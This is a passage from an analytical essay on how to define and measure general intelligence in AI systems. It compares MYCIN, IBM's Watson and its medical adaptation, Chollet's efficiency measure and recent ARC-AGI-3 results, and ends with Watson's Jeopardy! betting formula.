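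Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality separately from performance. Above a level for systems that can't perform any task, they have five levels:

1. The system masters one task and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
2. It masters a group of closely related tasks.
3. It works across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
4. It covers the majority of the domains in which people do cognitive work.
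5. It can do every cognitive task that humans can.

They put AlphaGo on the first level, Waymo's self-driving car on the second, and the language models GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the third. MYCIN belongs on the first or second, depending on whether blood infections and meningitis count as one task or two. Watson's place is also debatable. Like AlphaGo, it played one game, but the game's clues covered thousands of subjects, and some required arithmetic or wordplay. The top level poses a different problem, because no individual human can do everything that humans can do. A surgeon who speaks only English, for example, cannot translate Finnish poetry. She reaches the top level only if it includes what she could have learned, and the same would then have to apply to machines.

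In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and hearing, and make each worth 10% of the total. A system gets a score for each ability as well as an overall score. Watson would earn most of its marks for general knowledge, but even full marks there would add only 10% to its total. MYCIN would score close to zero because it covered little except infections.

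| Scheme | MYCIN | Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow, probably expert or higher on meningitis | Narrow, virtuoso at *Jeopardy!* |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Level 1 or 2 | Level 1, possibly 2 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to zero | Low, mostly from general knowledge |

The schemes give the same result for MYCIN and Watson because both systems have a very limited range. They can give different results for a system with many abilities and a few serious gaps. A language model that could learn nothing new after its training might still do most of the tasks on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's fourth level, but it would lose marks for memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, which shows a gap that a single level would hide.

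### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any scheme for giving AI systems an overall score for general intelligence is arbitrary. Whoever designs the scheme has to sort all tasks into types, decide how important each type is, measure performance on each and combine the results. She could also add a rule that great success at one type cannot make up for incompetence at another. They argue that whatever she chooses, someone else could make different but about equally plausible choices and get very different scores.

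Their argument applies to the list of abilities as well as the weights. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, understanding speech and grasping things with five fingers all take a great deal of processing. A measure that leaves these out ignores much of what human brains do, but including them requires deciding how much weight to give good eyesight relative to skill at verbal puzzles. No fact about intelligence seems to settle that.

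Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one impressive success nor one bizarre failure settles whether a system has general intelligence. Their example of a failure is image-recognition software that completely mislabels a picture after researchers make changes too small for people to notice. Some critics take this as proof that the software understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which found that such software responds consistently to features of images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare its mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

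Neither Watson's "Toronto" answer nor its victory shows whether it was narrow or general. The case against counting MYCIN and Watson as general intelligence rests on design limits that ruled out whole classes of tasks, rather than on isolated mistakes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

Given that concession, the best reply for people who want to measure generality may be that some comparisons come out the same under every weighting. In the toy case, an agent with a reward of 0.6 in all three environments beats one with 0.5 in all three, whatever the weights. Physicians could do nearly everything that MYCIN could and a great deal more, so MYCIN could come out ahead only if choosing antibiotics got almost all the weight. The choice of weights decides the result when each side has large advantages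 over the other, as people and current language models do.

Researchers can say which tasks they mean when they call a system general. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim that a system is AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Dhar and colleagues similarly ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing, rather than a permanent list of the tasks that constitute intelligence. A hospital could weight tasks by how often its doctors face them and how much harm a mistake would do. These weights would follow from the hospital's purpose, so they would not be arbitrary.

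This answers the charge of arbitrariness but gives up the idea of unrestricted generality. The hospital would learn how general a system was across its own work, but nothing about law or engineering. To measure general intelligence as such, Dhar and colleagues would have to say what the sample should represent, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that question has no neutral answer.

Majumdar also shows that a yes-or-no verdict can be fragile even after someone has specified the tasks. Suppose a system must succeed at 95% of them to qualify as AGI, and it succeeds at exactly 95%. If the tasks it fails become one percentage point more common, its average falls by only one point, but it no longer qualifies, even though the system has not changed. Reporting a score for each type of task avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own weights.

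Chilson and Schwitzgebel stress that a single number loses a lot of information when the abilities it summarises are weakly correlated. Language models' scores on different tests correlate strongly, so one number may summarise these models fairly well, at least on familiar tests. It does less well outside those tests. When Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on a set of abstract puzzles with users' preferences between the models' answers, users did not always prefer the models that did better on the puzzles.

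### Whether narrow skills add up

If general intelligence is a matter of range, engineers might be able to reach it by adding one skill after another. Kurzweil, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, expected something similar. He predicted that researchers would refine and combine their methods, so that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" and perform more flexibly.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that every improvement in a program is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell takes up the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), saying that AI researchers have been overconfident partly because they believed narrow and general intelligence lie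 on one continuum.

The monkey comparison illustrates the mistake but does not prove that AI researchers are making it. Climbing trees is not progress towards a moon landing because rockets work in a completely different way. Whether a quiz program is a step towards general intelligence depends on whether the methods that make it good at quizzes also help with other tasks. MYCIN's builders could reuse its reasoning program for new subjects, but they had to write new rules for each one, as Dreyfus would have expected.

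A collection of separate specialists would also have trouble with tasks that need several skills at once. A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs, and although most pairs never matter together, nobody could work out in advance which ones will. For McCarthy's cholera patient, one program might choose the right antibiotic and another might plan how to replace lost fluid, but something still has to determine that the patient needs both and that the fluid is more urgent. The collection lacks an important part of general intelligence if people have to make that decision, and a further program that made it would need much of the common sense that the specialists lack.

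Language models have given Kurzweil's prediction some support, since they can do far more kinds of tasks than MYCIN or Watson. Their developers trained single models on very broad collections of text instead of joining narrow programs together, and many skills developed from the same training. Language models are therefore evidence against the idea that AI must remain narrow, but they do not show that combining separate narrow skills would produce general intelligence.

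Kriuk's self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) denies that large models are a route to general intelligence. It accepts that they cover a very wide range of tasks but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", because people still choose the instructions and training settings, and a model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem. The first objection has some force, since a system that needs expert help with every new task is less general than one that does not. But writing an instruction is much less work than reprogramming a system. The second objection seems too strict, because most definitions of general intelligence concern what a system can achieve and do not require it to rebuild itself.

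Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether generality is worth pursuing. Like Yampolskiy, they deny that humans are general. They think people are specialised for tasks that mattered to their survival, and overlook this because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with ordinary chess software. A system with limited resources will also generally do better at one task if it does not have to divide them among many. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a system designed to predict the structure of proteins. They doubt that a system built to fold laundry as well would match it at that task.

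Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He believes human brains are general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

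Their reply is sound if "general" means able to learn everything, but few people use the word so strictly. The Carlsen example is weaker because it concerns how well humans play chess, not how many things they can do. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' terms, it shows limited capability, which is compatible with high generality. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely. In the real world, some kinds of problem are more common than others, so one method can do better than another across the problems people meet.

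The argument about limited resources is more persuasive, though Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, and that a broad system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts. Some language models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. If a broad model equalled AlphaFold, Goldfeder and colleagues could attribute this to specialisation inside the model, so the result would not clearly count against their argument.

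One proposed alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform humans at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills, which is close to François Chollet's measure of intelligence as learning efficiency. The ability to produce new specialist systems would then count for more than a collection of existing ones. MYCIN and Watson would also do badly by this standard. Engineers had to prepare each of them for new subjects, so the time it took would reflect the engineers' abilities more than the programs'.

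## Whether a skill carries over to a new domain

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a human can learn to build both hives and dams by watching bees and beavers, but bees do not build dams and beavers cannot learn to build hives. They compare the AI programs of their day to these animals. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether human intelligence is truly general, since people are better at some kinds of thinking than others, but they are sure it applies far more widely than that of other animals. For example, people have walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to deal with anything like a vacuum.

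A beaver can build a better dam than a person who has never built anything. The person is still more general because of what she could do after watching and practising, which a test of present skill would not measure. Bees can build hives without working out how, because the skill evolved. Engineers can similarly build a skill into a program, and then its performance is little evidence of what it could learn by itself.

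### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. He argues that comparing humans and machines at particular tasks is misleading, because developers can make a system very good at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, even if it remains unable to handle anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

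Chollet uses this definition to explain why chess misled people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which a chess program need not have. He thinks that people who accuse critics of moving the goalposts confuse intelligence with its product. The programmers showed intelligence by writing the program, which is only the product of that intelligence. He concludes that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills over a broad range. Such skill can still be evidence of intelligence.

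Chollet's formal model separates an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. During training, the system produces a program for the task, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to produce a better program. The final program is then run on new situations without further help from the system. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. MYCIN resembles a skill program for choosing antibiotics, and the people at Stanford who wrote and corrected its rules did the work of the intelligent system.

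In simplified form, Chollet's formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Value is the importance that the people doing the measuring attach to the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is high when a perfect solution to the practice cases would be little help with the test cases.
- Priors are the relevant information that the system has before it starts.
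- Experience is the relevant information that it receives during training.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes general intelligence as how quickly a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them.

Suppose three programs interpret breathing tests equally well. For each program, the task has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The table gives priors and experience as shares of the information a full solution requires.

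| Program | Priors | Experience | Score for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers wrote the whole solution | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Learns from many examples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Learns from a few examples | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

An ordinary test could not separate the three systems, because they have the same skill. The hand-written program scores above zero on this task, but the formula averages scores over many tasks. Over 100 tasks, the hand-written program would average 0.006 if it could do only this one, while the program that learns from a few examples would average 1.0 if it could learn half of them as efficiently as this one.

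Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones:

- *None.* A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible line of play never meets anything uncertain.
- *Local.* The system handles new cases of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs after training on many others.
- *Broad.* The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
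- *Extreme.* The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. Chollet wrote in 2019 that humans, and possibly other intelligent animals, were the only examples.

MYCIN and Watson both generalised locally, to new cases of the task they were built for. MYCIN could advise on a new meningitis patient, and Watson could answer a new *Jeopardy!* clue. Watson's clues covered many subjects but all came in the same form.

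Some readers accept that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but not that it is the whole of it, as the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues. An elderly physician might solve cases that defeat her colleagues but now learn new techniques slowly. Most people would call her intelligent for what she can do today, but Chollet's measure counts only how she acquired that ability. Chollet wants a definition that helps researchers build flexible systems, and he doesn't claim that his is the only correct one. Slow learning is a defect in a system that has to face the unexpected.

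*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* infers from Chollet's definition that a more intelligent system is also a more general one, so that generality is a matter of degree. This follows only if the comparison covers a wide range of tasks. A program that learned board games very efficiently but could learn nothing else would rate as highly intelligent if the tasks were board games, but not if they were human jobs. Someone has to choose the range of tasks and the value of each, as with the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. Chollet accepts this and chooses tasks that matter to humans.

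Measuring priors is harder, because nobody knows how much of a language model's training text is relevant to a given puzzle. Chollet's solution is to use only test tasks that require no acquired knowledge, including language. According to the theory of "core knowledge" in developmental psychology, humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. A test that relies only on these should put humans and machines on roughly equal terms, though a machine may still have had far more practice at similar puzzles.

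### Who does the adapting

A program may handle a situation it has never met because its developer has seen that situation before and prepared the program for it. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations new to the system "system-centric generalisation", and the ability to handle situations also new to the developer "developer-aware generalisation". A program with hand-written rules for sorting photographs shows developer-aware generalisation only when it correctly sorts photographs unlike those its programmer used to write the rules.

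MYCIN's builders made EMYCIN by removing MYCIN's medical rules. Researchers then used EMYCIN to make PUFF, which interprets tests of lung function. PUFF used the same backward chaining, certainty factors and way of displaying rules as MYCIN. But MYCIN's knowledge of bacteria didn't help PUFF interpret breathing tests, so people had to work out with a lung specialist what the measurements meant and write new rules.

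Much carried over from MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, to PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease, but mostly through the engineers. They reused MYCIN's reasoning program and their experience in turning a specialist's knowledge into rules. PUFF is good evidence that backward chaining suits more than one medical subject, but not that MYCIN could learn a second one, because people supplied the new rules.

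A skill may fail to carry over even when the subject stays the same. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system from the 1970s that diagnosed abdominal pain at a hospital in Leeds, England, using the probabilities of symptoms in different diseases. It did about as well as experienced clinicians there, but attempts to adapt it to other hospitals or regions failed. Some image-recognition systems have had similar trouble in new hospitals.

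Lally and colleagues also cite a review of 162 systems that support clinical decisions, which found that systems were more likely to succeed in trials when their developers evaluated them. The developers may have judged their own work generously. They may also have known how to keep a system within its limits, in which case their knowledge accounted for part of its success.

The distinction between transfer by a system and adaptation by its engineers is not perfectly sharp, because people also need help to learn a new subject. A medical student learns cardiology from teachers, textbooks and practice questions with answers, but nobody has to redesign her brain first. The kind of help a system needs is therefore more informative than whether it needs any. A system that can learn a new subject from the materials people use shows more transfer than one whose engineers must write new components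 for it.

### Moving Watson to medicine

Soon after the *Jeopardy!* match, IBM announced that it would make Watson available for medicine. Watson was better suited to transfer than MYCIN because it drew on ordinary text and learned from past questions how to weigh evidence. In principle, IBM could give it medical textbooks and questions without writing a rule for each disease.

In slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, a physician who helped train Watson divides the work of adapting it to medicine into three parts. *Content adaptation* meant adding medical books, journals and guidelines. *Training adaptation* meant supplying medical questions with correct answers, so that Watson could learn new weights for its evidence. *Functional adaptation* meant writing new components to analyse medical questions, find candidate answers and assess the evidence for them. A student also needs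 content and training, but her education includes nothing like functional adaptation.

IBM called the whole procedure AdaptWatson. Ferrucci and Brown (2012), in *AdaptWatson*, describe it as a cycle that different groups of people carry out:

1. Systems engineers assemble the current version, train its statistical parts and run it on test questions. The team keeps some of these questions out of its own sight, so that it cannot tune the system to them.
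2. Experts in the subject check the answers and the evidence. Watson sometimes gives a correct answer that is missing from the answer key.
3. Researchers sort the wrong answers into classes according to what caused them.
4. For each class, they estimate the "headroom", which is how much accuracy would rise if they eliminated that class of error. They abandon problems that are too narrow to be worth the effort.
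5. They add new sources or write new algorithms, keep the algorithms that raise accuracy, and start again.

*Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a set of IBM slides, shows how engineers found the cause of an error in DeepQA. If no source contained the answer, they looked for new sources. If a source had the answer but the search missed it, they improved the search. If the search found the right passage but DeepQA did not extract the answer as a candidate, they developed a new way to generate candidates. The slides also cover candidates that DeepQA had assigned to the wrong type and evidence that it had scored badly.

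Kohn also gives examples of individual components. IBM's *Jeopardy!* software for handling dates and the order of events could be useful in medicine because the order of symptoms matters. Engineers could adapt the geography software to the human body, for instance to follow a pain that starts in the fingertips and moves up the arm. But they needed new algorithms to match patients' everyday words to medical terms.

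The geography example most resembles human transfer, because it applies knowledge of places on a map to places on a body. However, a person noticed the similarity and rewrote the software. Watson itself learned new weights from medical questions. This was real learning, but it was limited to components that people had chosen.

Ferrucci and Brown write that adapting Watson to a new domain requires inventing new technology, because the problems have no straightforward solutions. Research on new algorithms was the most expensive part, and they expected this expense to shrink as components accumulated. If it did, later adaptations would cost less, but only because people had already written more of the software. To show that Watson itself had become better at learning, IBM would have had to show that, with the same software, Watson needed fewer examples for each new subject.

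### The medical tests

IBM's first medical questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition run by the American College of Physicians. *Watson* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) describes how DeepQA might support clinical decisions and reports the first steps towards it. The NIST slides mention 5,000 questions from the competition and a test on 188 unseen ones. The test measured how often Watson's top answer was correct among the questions it answered.

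One question asks for the syndrome in which a gallstone presses on the bile duct and narrows it (Mirizzi's syndrome). Another asks which gene causes a certain inherited bowel disease. Most *Jeopardy!* questions cover very different subjects, but they have almost the same form, a short description that points to a name. A good score would therefore show that Watson's method works on medical facts when it has new sources and thousands of practice questions. It would show much less about diagnosing a patient, because a patient's records do not point to a single name.

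Lally and colleagues tested something closer to diagnosis. They used practice questions for medical examinations, which describe a patient in a paragraph and offer five or six possible answers. The answer usually isn't in any one document. For example, one question describes a patient with a tremor at rest, an expressionless face and difficulty walking, and asks which part of his nervous system is affected. Recognising Parkinson's disease first helps, although the question does not ask for a diagnosis.

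When Lally and colleagues asked medical experts how they solved such questions, many drew diagrams leading from symptoms through likely causes to a conclusion. WatsonPaths builds a similar diagram. It picks out the important facts about the patient and sends Watson short questions, such as what a particular finding might indicate. It adds Watson's answers to the diagram as possible links, then works back from each possible answer in the same way. Finally, it calculates which answer the whole diagram supports best.

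Lally and colleagues split 2,190 questions into 1,000 for training, 690 for development, and 500 for the final test. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time.

| System | All 500 questions | The 156 that asked for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

WatsonPaths was significantly more accurate than Watson on both sets, with a larger advantage for diagnosis. On the remaining 344 questions, accuracy works out to about 37% for Watson and 41% for WatsonPaths.

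Watson, which had beaten Jennings and Rutter, answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, even after IBM had adapted it and given it the possible answers. It did well when one phrase in the question was strongly associated with the correct diagnosis. It did worse when a second finding ruled out the obvious diagnosis, or when the obvious diagnosis left a symptom unexplained. Irrelevant details also misled it because its original design treated every part of a question as potentially important, which suits a quiz clue of a dozen words but not a medical record.

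WatsonPaths reduced these problems, but people found the solution by studying how experts think and then built it into the system. Lally and colleagues designed the method to be general and suggest that it could also diagnose faults in cars, given suitable texts and questions. That would make WatsonPaths more flexible than MYCIN, whose rules had no use outside medicine. In a new subject, WatsonPaths would still not choose the texts or decide which questions to put to Watson.

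A system could also improve on medical examination questions without acquiring an ability that matters in treating patients. Lally and colleagues doubted that reasoning about events in time was necessary to do well on the American medical licensing examination, and WatsonPaths would have needed a major extension to reason explicitly about events. Treating McCarthy's cholera patient requires this kind of reasoning, because he may die before the antibiotic takes effect.

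### Watson in hospitals

Several American hospitals began working with IBM on their own versions of Watson. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School* reported that Mark Kris, an oncologist at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, was looking forward to late 2013, when Watson would be fully trained and ready to help with diagnoses and treatment plans. In 2015, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the expected revolution in medicine had not arrived.

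By then IBM was combining Watson's components differently for each medical customer, and each version needed its own work. Computer scientists and clinicians assembled reference texts, entered cases and asked thousands of questions. Watson adjusted itself when it made mistakes, but researchers also changed its algorithms by hand. This was closer to making several specialist programs from one set of parts than to one program learning several specialities.

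Watson's ability to search huge amounts of text was less useful than IBM's customers had hoped. When Memorial Sloan Kettering wanted to model the decisions of its lung-cancer specialists, some of the right answers were not in any journal or guideline, so the developers had to learn them by watching the specialists work. IEEE Spectrum noted the irony that AI researchers looked down on early programs built from experts' rules, while the medical versions of Watson were a more sophisticated attempt at something similar.

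Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, also depended on expert judgement. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the system took in large amounts of data but based its recommendations only on its training, not on insights from those data. IBM had published no scientific papers on how the system affected physicians and patients. A South Korean cancer specialist who had used it said the system was still in its "toddler stage".

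Poor records also caused trouble. The NIST slides describe electronic records full of inconsistent abbreviations, misspellings and copied text, with lists of problems that contradicted one another. A physician could not search one patient's record for the word "rash". At the Cleveland Clinic, the physician Neil Mehta was training another version of Watson to turn such records into something doctors and programs could use. He told IEEE Spectrum that they were "not there yet".

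Bad records are partly an excuse for Watson, because no system can recover facts that nobody wrote down. But physicians work with the same records. They can usually guess what a misspelt word means, or recognise that a problem on the list cleared up years ago. Watson's difficulty with such material is therefore some evidence that its skill with language did not carry over well from the edited texts it used for *Jeopardy!*

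Watson also faced obstacles unrelated to its abilities. Many American insurers pay for each test and visit, so a program that makes care more efficient may reduce a hospital's income. Robert Wachter, a specialist in hospital medicine, told IEEE Spectrum that the problem was also social, clinical, ethical and institutional. A program with all the abilities of a good physician would have met most of the same obstacles.

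The Watson project at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, illustrates how hard it is to separate the limits of a system from bad management. The centre stopped the project in 2016 after spending about $62 million, according to an audit by the University of Texas System. The auditors criticised how the centre had handled contracts and payments, but expressly gave no opinion on how well the software worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of bad management, but not of whether Watson could have learned to advise on cancer.

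IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. This commercial failure is weak evidence about transfer, because sales are an unreliable measure of a product's quality. The engineers' own accounts and the examination questions provide stronger evidence. The accounts describe how much of the adaptation people had to do, and Watson's quiz skill was of only limited help on the examination questions.

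### Learning in unfamiliar environments: ARC-AGI-3

Chollet proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each task gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change. The test-taker has to infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. A program that has only stored the answers to old tasks should fail, because each new task has a new rule.

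ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an interactive successor to the earlier ARC-AGI tests. A system enters an unfamiliar environment that resembles a simple video game and receives no instructions in ordinary language. It has to explore, find out what its actions do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the environments. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at release, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

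In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the same model was run in two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness treats models from all companies alike. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve Astra's reasoning from one request to the next.

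An agent has to remember what it has discovered to explore well. Someone in a maze who could record her moves but not her reasons would have to keep working out why she had turned left. Preserved reasoning therefore plausibly accounts for much of the gap between the two scores. ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, because those models might also have scored higher with software made for them. The higher figure is more relevant to what Astra can do with suitable software.

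OpenAI's features are help from engineers, but they are less specialized than the help Watson received. Preserving reasoning can be useful in any long task, while software that matches patients' words to medical terms is useful only in medicine. If OpenAI did not design the features around the test's environments, they do little to weaken the claim that Astra learned those environments by itself.

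Astra also learned quickly by one measure. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This measure resembles the efficiency Chollet wanted to capture, but it counts only experience gained during the test. His formula also divides by what a system knew at the start, and Astra started with knowledge from an enormous amount of training. People also start with years of experience, so the comparison would be difficult even if OpenAI published everything that went into the model.

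Chollet distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developers. An environment may be new to Astra, but OpenAI's engineers had known since March what kind of test it was and could have trained the model on many similar games without seeing the ones in the test. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months could reflect better general learning, better preparation for games of this type, or both. Chollet warned in 2019 that adding more tasks to a benchmark does not solve this problem if developers know the tasks in advance. Scores on a new kind of interactive test that developers had no time to prepare for would help to decide between these explanations.

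The ARC Prize Foundation itself cautions that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI.

### How far new rules can be from old ones

A controlled experiment can show more precisely where transfer succeeds and where it stops. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a small neural network on puzzles like Sudoku. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once, and it has two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. For example, one rule requires the numbers on a diagonal to be different, and another requires each number in one row to be a fixed amount higher than the number below it in another row, counting from 6 back to 1.

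Gangloff and Hůla designed the puzzles partly because they doubted that ARC measures pure learning. ARC's tasks depend on human visual conventions, such as seeing a connected patch of colour as one object, so a system might do well because it already knows those conventions. With the puzzles, the experimenters know exactly which rules and combinations the network has seen, which nobody outside OpenAI can know about Astra.

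One version of the network received a symbolic description of the extra rules, another received two solved puzzles, and a third received neither and had to rely on the numbers already in the grid. The tests covered new puzzles, new combinations of familiar rules, pairs of rules that had never occurred together in training, and rules that had not occurred in training at all.

On puzzles that combined familiar rules in new ways, the network given descriptions of the rules solved 99% and the network given solved examples solved 95%. New rules were harder when their parts had never appeared together. For example, the training puzzles might include rules that link two rows and other rules about columns, but no rule that links two columns. A person who understood the description of a link between columns would apply it at once. On such rules, the network given descriptions did worse than the network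 given no information about them, while the network given solved examples still did better.

The descriptions were accurate, but the network used them wrongly. It had learned to act on familiar combinations of symbols, and an unfamiliar combination seems to have misled it. Gangloff and Hůla attribute the limit to how often related rules had occurred together in training, not to the size of the network or the form of the descriptions. Their network has only about a million parameters and was trained only on these puzzles, so large language models may not have the same limit. But the experiment shows that a system can recombine what it knows almost perfectly and still fail on problems slightly further from its training. A test with only new combinations would not have revealed this failure.

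ARC-AGI-3 tests more than the puzzles do because the agent must also discover the goal, but it leaves out much of what people do when they change fields. For years after moving from infectious diseases to cardiology, a physician uses what she learned about drugs, patients and her own mistakes. Success in an unfamiliar game does not show that a model could use what it learned there in a different kind of work a month later. Chollet's formal model also leaves out this carryover, since he assumes for simplicity that a system starts afresh with each task.

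Feedback is also much easier to get in a game. An agent can press a button, see what happens and try something else. A physician may wait weeks to see whether a patient recovers, and even then may not know whether the treatment was the reason. She also cannot try every drug on one patient to find out what each does. Watson's developers faced this difficulty when the right answers existed only in the practice of a few lung-cancer specialists.

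## What goals these systems have and whether intelligence needs them

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the goal of each game, but the designers fixed that goal in advance. A physician sometimes has to decide what a treatment is for. When a patient's cancer stops responding to drugs, she and the patient may agree to stop trying to cure it and focus on keeping him comfortable. They can't make that decision from laboratory results alone, because it depends on what he wants from the time he has left.

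Four questions help describe a system's goal structure: what goal it pursues, who set that goal, how the goal divides into subgoals, and whether the system can revise it. Some people think that the ability to revise goals is part of general intelligence, and that a system restricted to the goal its builders gave it cannot be generally intelligent, however well it performs.

### MYCIN, Watson and a physician

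MYCIN's goal was to recommend drugs for any organism that required treatment. Its builders set this goal in the rule that started every consultation, and backward chaining divided it into a tree of subgoals. The patient's details determined which branches MYCIN followed, but people had written all the branches beforehand. MYCIN could drop a subgoal, but it could not interrupt its search for a drug to deal with something more urgent, which the patient in McCarthy's cholera example needed it to do.

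Watson had two goals. DeepQA looked for the answer most likely to be correct. A separate strategy program tried to win the game by deciding how much to bet, which clue to pick next and when to press the buzzer. It ran on a single server, while thousands of processor cores worked on the clues.

A physician pursues many goals at once, which come from her patients, her profession, her employer, the law and herself. She also sets subgoals that nobody gave her, such as finding a neighbour who can drive a patient to the clinic.

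| | MYCIN | Watson | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it pursue? | Suitable drugs for an infection | Correct answers and victory in the game | A patient's health, comfort and wishes, among other things |
| Who set the goal? | Its builders | The IBM team | Patients, profession, employer, law and the physician herself |
| How does it divide into subgoals? | By rules that people wrote in advance | By components and strategies that the team chose | As she goes along, often in ways nobody planned |
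| Can the system revise it? | No, it can only drop subgoals | No, it can only change its moves | Yes, usually together with the patient |

Where a system's goals come from does not by itself determine whether it is intelligent. A new physician is no less intelligent because a hospital assigns her patients and duties. One could reply that she also has deeper goals that nobody assigned, such as staying alive. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) reserves the term "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present are arguably only living organisms. Physicians do differ from programs in this respect. But if intelligence required self-production and self-maintenance, no ordinary computer program could qualify, whatever it could do, and the requirement would not help distinguish MYCIN from a far more capable program.

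### How Watson decided what to bet

Three clues in each game of *Jeopardy!* are "Daily Doubles". Only the player who picked the clue may answer it, and she must first decide how much to bet. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, describe how Watson rated each possible bet:

E(bet) = p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

- p is the estimated chance that Watson will answer correctly, based on how it has done on earlier clues in the same category.
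- V is the estimated chance that Watson will go on to win the game with the resulting score. A neural network learned to make this estimate from millions of simulated games.
- E is the overall chance of winning if Watson makes the bet.

In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its opponents had $4,200 each. Watson had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so its estimated chance of answering the next one correctly was 75%, and the formula gave a best bet of about $9,300. At 45% the best bet would have been $5, and at 85% it would have been the whole $11,000.

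The team found such bets frightening, so they penalized bets with widely different outcomes and limited how much a wrong answer could hurt Watson's chances. Watson therefore bet $6,700, which reduced its estimated chance of winning only from 76.6% to 76.4%. It answered correctly, but a wrong answer would have left it with $4,300, still $100 ahead.

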